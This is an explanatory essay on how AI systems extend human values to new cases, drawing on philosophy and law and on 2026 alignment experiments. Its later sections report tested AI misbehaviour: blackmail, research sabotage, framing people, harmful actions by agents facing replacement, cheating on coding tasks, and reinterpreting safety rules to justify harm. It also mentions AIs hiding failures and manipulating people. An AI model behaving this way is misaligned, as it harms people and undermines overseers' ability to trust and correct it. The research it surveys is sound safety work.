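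Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, showed that two models can generalize differently from identical answers. They first trained two copies of the language model Llama 3.1 8B on different documents. One set attributed certain cheese preferences to valuing affordability, and the other attributed them to a liking for American culture. The researchers then trained both models on the same conversations, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie.

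The first model went on to prefer cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. As the sceptic would expect, the answers about cheese didn't determine how the models should continue. But the stated reasons affected what the models did, so people can influence how an AI extends their answers by explaining them.

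### Answers that count because of who gives them

One reply to the sceptic is to reject the fourth premise, that a choice is arbitrary unless something determined it in advance. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls contrasts a criminal trial with a series of fair bets. A fair trial can still reach the wrong verdict, because there is an independent standard for the right one: whether the defendant committed the crime. There is no independent standard for who should end up with the money after a series of bets. Any distribution of the money is fair if the bets were fair and everyone entered them freely.

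Asking a doctor about a lung is like the trial, while deciding about the teddies could be at least partly like the bets. Even if no answer was correct beforehand, a fair procedure might give one answer a standing that the others lack. An election can also work this way, since the winner has a right to the office that an equally able loser doesn't have.

This reply needs an account of which procedure is fair. Google DeepMind (2020) describes three approaches to aligning AI with people who hold different values:

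- Find an overlapping consensus between people's moral beliefs. Human rights are a promising example, because they have wide international support and people can justify them from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions.
- Ask which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society.
- Use social choice, which combines people's views through methods such as voting.

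An overlapping consensus would rule out hacking the stock ticker, but it probably wouldn't settle the question about the contented servant, because the relevant traditions developed without such beings. The veil of ignorance has a more basic problem, because someone has to decide whether the people behind the veil might turn out to be teddies. They would probably want strong protections for teddies if they might be one, and would have less reason to otherwise. But whether teddies count in this way is part of the open question. Voting also requires a decision about who votes and on what wording.

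Legitimacy therefore makes an answer less arbitrary only if people already agree enough about the procedure. They often do. A hospital can refer a decision to its ethics committee, or a country to its parliament, even if nobody knows what the outcome will be. A single annotator whom a company happened to hire has a much weaker claim to decide for everyone else.

### Choosing as a commitment

The philosopher Ruth Chang gives a different reason to reject the fourth premise. In work including *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better than the other but they aren't equally good.

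Suppose someone can't rank a career as a lawyer above or below one as a musician. If the careers were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make law the better choice, but many people still couldn't rank the two after the raise. Chang takes cases like this as evidence that "better", "worse" and "equal" don't cover every comparison.

When options are on a par, the reasons a person already has don't favour either. Chang argues that the person can then commit to one, which gives them a new reason to pursue it. Someone who commits to a career in music, for example, gains a reason to practise. A coin toss could select the same career without creating this reason. Chang contrasts committing with drifting, in which someone ends up with an option they never committed to.

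This describes some of the answers people give an AI very well. A family might decide to treat its household robot as a family member, then arrange its life accordingly. The concept of a family didn't require this, but the decision isn't arbitrary in the way a coin toss is.

However, the reply depends on people committing to an answer. Someone who rates the same chatbot response very differently on different occasions has probably not committed to anything. An AI could mistake one of these quick ratings for a considered decision. It could reduce this risk by asking whether the person still endorses their answer after seeing its consequences.

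Commitments also mainly give reasons to the people who make them. If a shareholder commits to regarding the teddies as pets, this doesn't give a teddy a reason to accept being a pet, or other citizens a reason to allow it. Decisions about how to treat others need further justification, such as a fair procedure.

Chang's account of these comparisons is also controversial. John Broome, for example, argues that hard comparisons are vague, meaning that it is indeterminate which option is better. If he is right, the person is choosing how to make a vague standard more precise. They could still stand by the choice, but it would be less clear that they were responding to a special relation between the options.

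### How courts extend an open-textured term

Courts have long had to apply general words to things nobody foresaw. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car is unclear. Hart calls this uncertainty the open texture of law.

The people who banned vehicles from the park may have wanted quiet and never thought about toy cars. When a child brings one, someone must choose between quiet and children's enjoyment of their toys. In Hart's account, this choice makes the original aim more definite and settles what "vehicle" means for this rule. Hart therefore accepts that the answer is partly a new decision, but he expects it to have reasons that other people can examine.

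A court's decision can also bind later courts by limiting what they can decide without contradicting it. Suppose a court allows toy cars because they are slow and quiet. If someone then brings a slow and quiet electric wheelchair for a doll, the same reasons clearly apply. An electric scooter is quiet but fast, so the next court must decide whether both properties mattered. If it bans the scooter because speed is dangerous, a third court has more precedent to guide it than the first did.

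This makes the problem of extending answers easier, but doesn't remove it. Hart points out that rules for interpreting rules also contain general words, so they need interpretation too. Precedents can conflict, and lawyers can describe the same precedent broadly or narrowly. Ronald Dworkin disagreed with Hart, arguing that even hard cases usually have a right answer, the one that fits the best justification of the law as a whole. If Dworkin is right, fewer legal concepts are indeterminate than Hart believed, and judges more often discover an answer than make one.

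AI developers already borrow from this model. In *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discussed analogies between constitutional law and the 20,000-word constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude, including fidelity to the text.

Li and colleagues ran an experiment relevant to whether giving reasons helps. They wrote three versions of a set of guidelines for AI models, all with the same five core rules. One contained only the rules, another also explained the values behind them, and a third split each rule into many more specific ones. The second and third were about the same length.

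Models that learned only the rules sometimes reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify harmful actions. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reasoning was 20% with the rules alone, 12% with the more specific rules and 2% with the explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. Explanations therefore seem to help models extend rules as intended, at least in these tests.

Courts have safeguards that an AI may lack. They usually decide one case at a time, after hearing both sides, and a higher court can correct them. An AI could apply a doubtful extension to a million cases before anyone noticed. The comparison with law is strongest if the AI records its reasons for each decision, lets people challenge the decision and delays irreversible actions.

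### Guided and explicit generalisation

Some of these remedies assume that there is time to ask someone, and that the person will understand the case. Armstrong argues that capable AIs will meet cases no human has faced, such as imperfect digital copies of people or minds that are part human and part language model. An AI would then have to extend human values itself. Armstrong calls this ability value generalisation, and in a series of posts in 2026 distinguishes three ways to extend a concept:

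- In naive generalisation, the AI keeps using the features it has learned, such as the background in photographs of cows.
- In guided generalisation, people supply the judgement by correcting the AI and overseeing what it does.
- In explicit generalisation, the AI has its own procedure for extending concepts in much the way people do. Human oversight helps, but the AI doesn't depend on it.

Training several rules and asking a person to choose between them is mainly guided generalisation. Armstrong accepts that enough human judgements might eventually teach an AI to extend values well, but sees little reason to be confident of this. The AI could learn to hide its failures first.

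Armstrong also argues that following people's present values isn't enough. We don't yet know what we will prefer in very different circumstances, and in some of them we can't say what would count as pressure or trickery. An AI could push us into such circumstances without violating any of our current ideas about manipulation.

Values are harder to extend than factual concepts in one respect. Scientists could abandon the idea of a "vital force" when it stopped being useful for explaining life. An AI whose goal is to prevent human suffering can't abandon "suffering" in the same way. When its model of the world changes, it has to identify what counts as suffering in the new model, and no experiment can show that it has chosen correctly.

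In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) proposes that a small team develop this ability in stages. The AI would first learn to recognise when a new situation matters for its values, then learn which concepts are relevant, and finally learn to reach a decision. The early stages would also help it ask people much better questions, because an AI that knew a situation was unfamiliar, and why, could stop and ask about it. Armstrong admits that the research would probably make AIs more capable in general as well as better at extending values, which adds a risk.

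Explicit generalisation could help when there is nobody to ask, but it doesn't answer the sceptic's argument about indeterminate concepts. If nobody's values settle a case, the AI's answer is as much a new decision as a person's would be. The AI's designers also have to choose the procedure for extending values. Armstrong acknowledged part of this difficulty when he told Filan that what counts as extrapolating "well" is itself a value judgement, and so needs extrapolating too.

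An AI that decides alone also loses the legitimacy that a fair procedure can give. Rawls stressed that people must actually carry out the procedure. For example, fair bets justify the final distribution of money only if people made them. Similarly, even if an AI perfectly predicts the result of a vote, its decision lacks the legitimacy that holding the vote could give.

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith accepts that there may be no objectively correct way to extend a moral concept to a question such as whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable. People can still want the AI to extend it in "our" way, even if they can't say exactly what that is. Teaching this to an AI would then be less like teaching it science and more like bringing it up in a culture. As Carlsmith notes, different people may extend their values differently, so someone still has to choose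 whose way the AI should learn.

Carlsmith is less worried than Armstrong about leaving most of these questions open. An AI that is unsure can often ask a human, and people get philosophical questions wrong all the time without disaster. Unusual cases may also matter less because they are unusual. Someone who values life may be unsure whether a self-copying pattern in a computer program is alive, but they may also care less about it than about an animal.

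Manipulation is the main exception. A very capable AI would have to judge whether it was manipulating people in ways they couldn't understand. Asking them wouldn't reliably help, since the manipulation could have shaped their answer. So even an AI that defers to people on everything else seems to need some ability to extend the concept of manipulation without their help.

Another proposal is to keep many possible values in play. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) argues that an AI should protect the people and institutions that allow moral thinking to continue, and guarantee a minimum of welfare meanwhile. The AI would spread its belief over many value systems. When new moral evidence arrived, it would change its weights from *p* to the new weights *q* that fit the evidence and make this quantity as small as possible:

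Σ *q* · log(*q* / *p*)

Suppose three value systems have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and people make a decision that rules out the third. The new weights are 0.625, 0.375 and 0. The formula keeps the first two in the same proportion, so the AI infers nothing from the decision about which of them is better. But someone must first work out which systems the decision rules out. People might reject the teddies because of the brain tissue or because of the servitude, and the formula can't determine which.

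### Whether trained values carry over to new situations

Armstrong's case for explicit generalisation would be weaker if ordinary training already taught models to extend values well. Several studies from 2026 tested whether it does, with mixed results.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to show 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction (*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*). They wrote realistic conversations in 12 areas, such as health, law and engineering, and rewarded responses that showed the traits. These conversations made up 5% of the training. A comparison model received the same amount of training without them.

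The researchers also trained one model on conversations about health alone, and another on the original conversations with rewards only for being helpful and following instructions. The table compares each with the standard model:

| Training | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial traits, all areas | 53 separate tests of safety, honesty and health advice | Better on 44, significantly better on 30, significantly worse on 3 |
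| Beneficial traits, health only | 19 tests unrelated to health | Better on 17, significantly better on 14, significantly worse on 1 |
| Same conversations, rewards for helpfulness only | 10 representative tests | No significant improvement |

The health result is striking because some of the tests looked nothing like the training. On impossible coding tasks, for example, the score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400, though the transfer was still far from complete. The rewards seem to have made the difference, since the conversations alone didn't help (last row).

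How developers teach a value seems to matter a lot. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the example responses also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%.

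A larger set of these examples, about 85 million tokens (short pieces of text), brought the rate down to about 1%. The researchers got the same improvement from 3 million tokens of a quite different kind, in which Claude advised users facing their own dilemmas. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader set of safety tests. Training on near-copies of the dilemmas had fixed the behaviour the researchers measured but had not reduced misbehaviour on the broader tests.

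An especially important step in preparing the advice was having Claude reread each response alongside the relevant part of its constitution and rewrite the response to fit better. Without this step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%. People had written the constitution, but a model worked out what it required in each dilemma, so the method already combines human guidance with some extension by the AI.

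Li and colleagues found a similar benefit from explanations in tests where an AI agent learns that its company may replace it. Training on both documents and example conversations reduced harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on example conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%.

AI agents can now find some of these training methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents work on ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* notes that the tests only approximate real misbehaviour,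 and that the team didn't check whether the gains would last through extensive further training.

By the end of the year, Anthropic's interpretability team was still cautious. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the more encouraging experiments, which found large differences between training methods. Lindsey also reported that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. If so, it will become harder to tell from a model's explanation which rule it is following.

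The evidence suggests that trained values can carry over to situations that look very different, but that developers can't rely on this. Like the image benchmarks, these tests mainly concern hidden concepts, since the researchers already knew that a model shouldn't blackmail an engineer or invent medical evidence. The tests don't show how a model would extend a value to a case like the teddies.

### Which premises hold for each kind of concept

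The sceptic's argument therefore has different force for a collapsed lung and for a contented servant:

| Premise | Hidden concept: a collapsed lung | Indeterminate concept: a contented servant |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is a new decision | False. The doctor reports a fact and can be wrong. | True, although some answers are clearly unacceptable. |
| Someone has already set up the question | True, but further cases can reveal a bad setup. | True, and there may be no fact that shows which setup was right. |
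| The AI must extend the answer | True, but doctors can check the extension on other patients. | True, and some extensions need new decisions. |
| A choice that nothing determined in advance is arbitrary | Not relevant, because the state of the lung determines the answer. | False in general. Reasons, commitment or a fair procedure can support the choice. |

In the lung example, the argument fails at its first step. The remaining risks are practical. The candidate rules may all be wrong, or the AI may extend the human's answer badly, and engineers can measure both risks.

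In the servant's case, the sceptic is right that asking a human moves the arbitrary choice, but asking can also make the choice less arbitrary. The choice may be nearly as arbitrary as before if the AI asks one hurried person a leading question and applies the answer everywhere. It is much less arbitrary if the people affected can discuss the question, give reasons and change the decision later. The AI also has to keep the decision reversible, which it wouldn't do if it had already made a million teddies.
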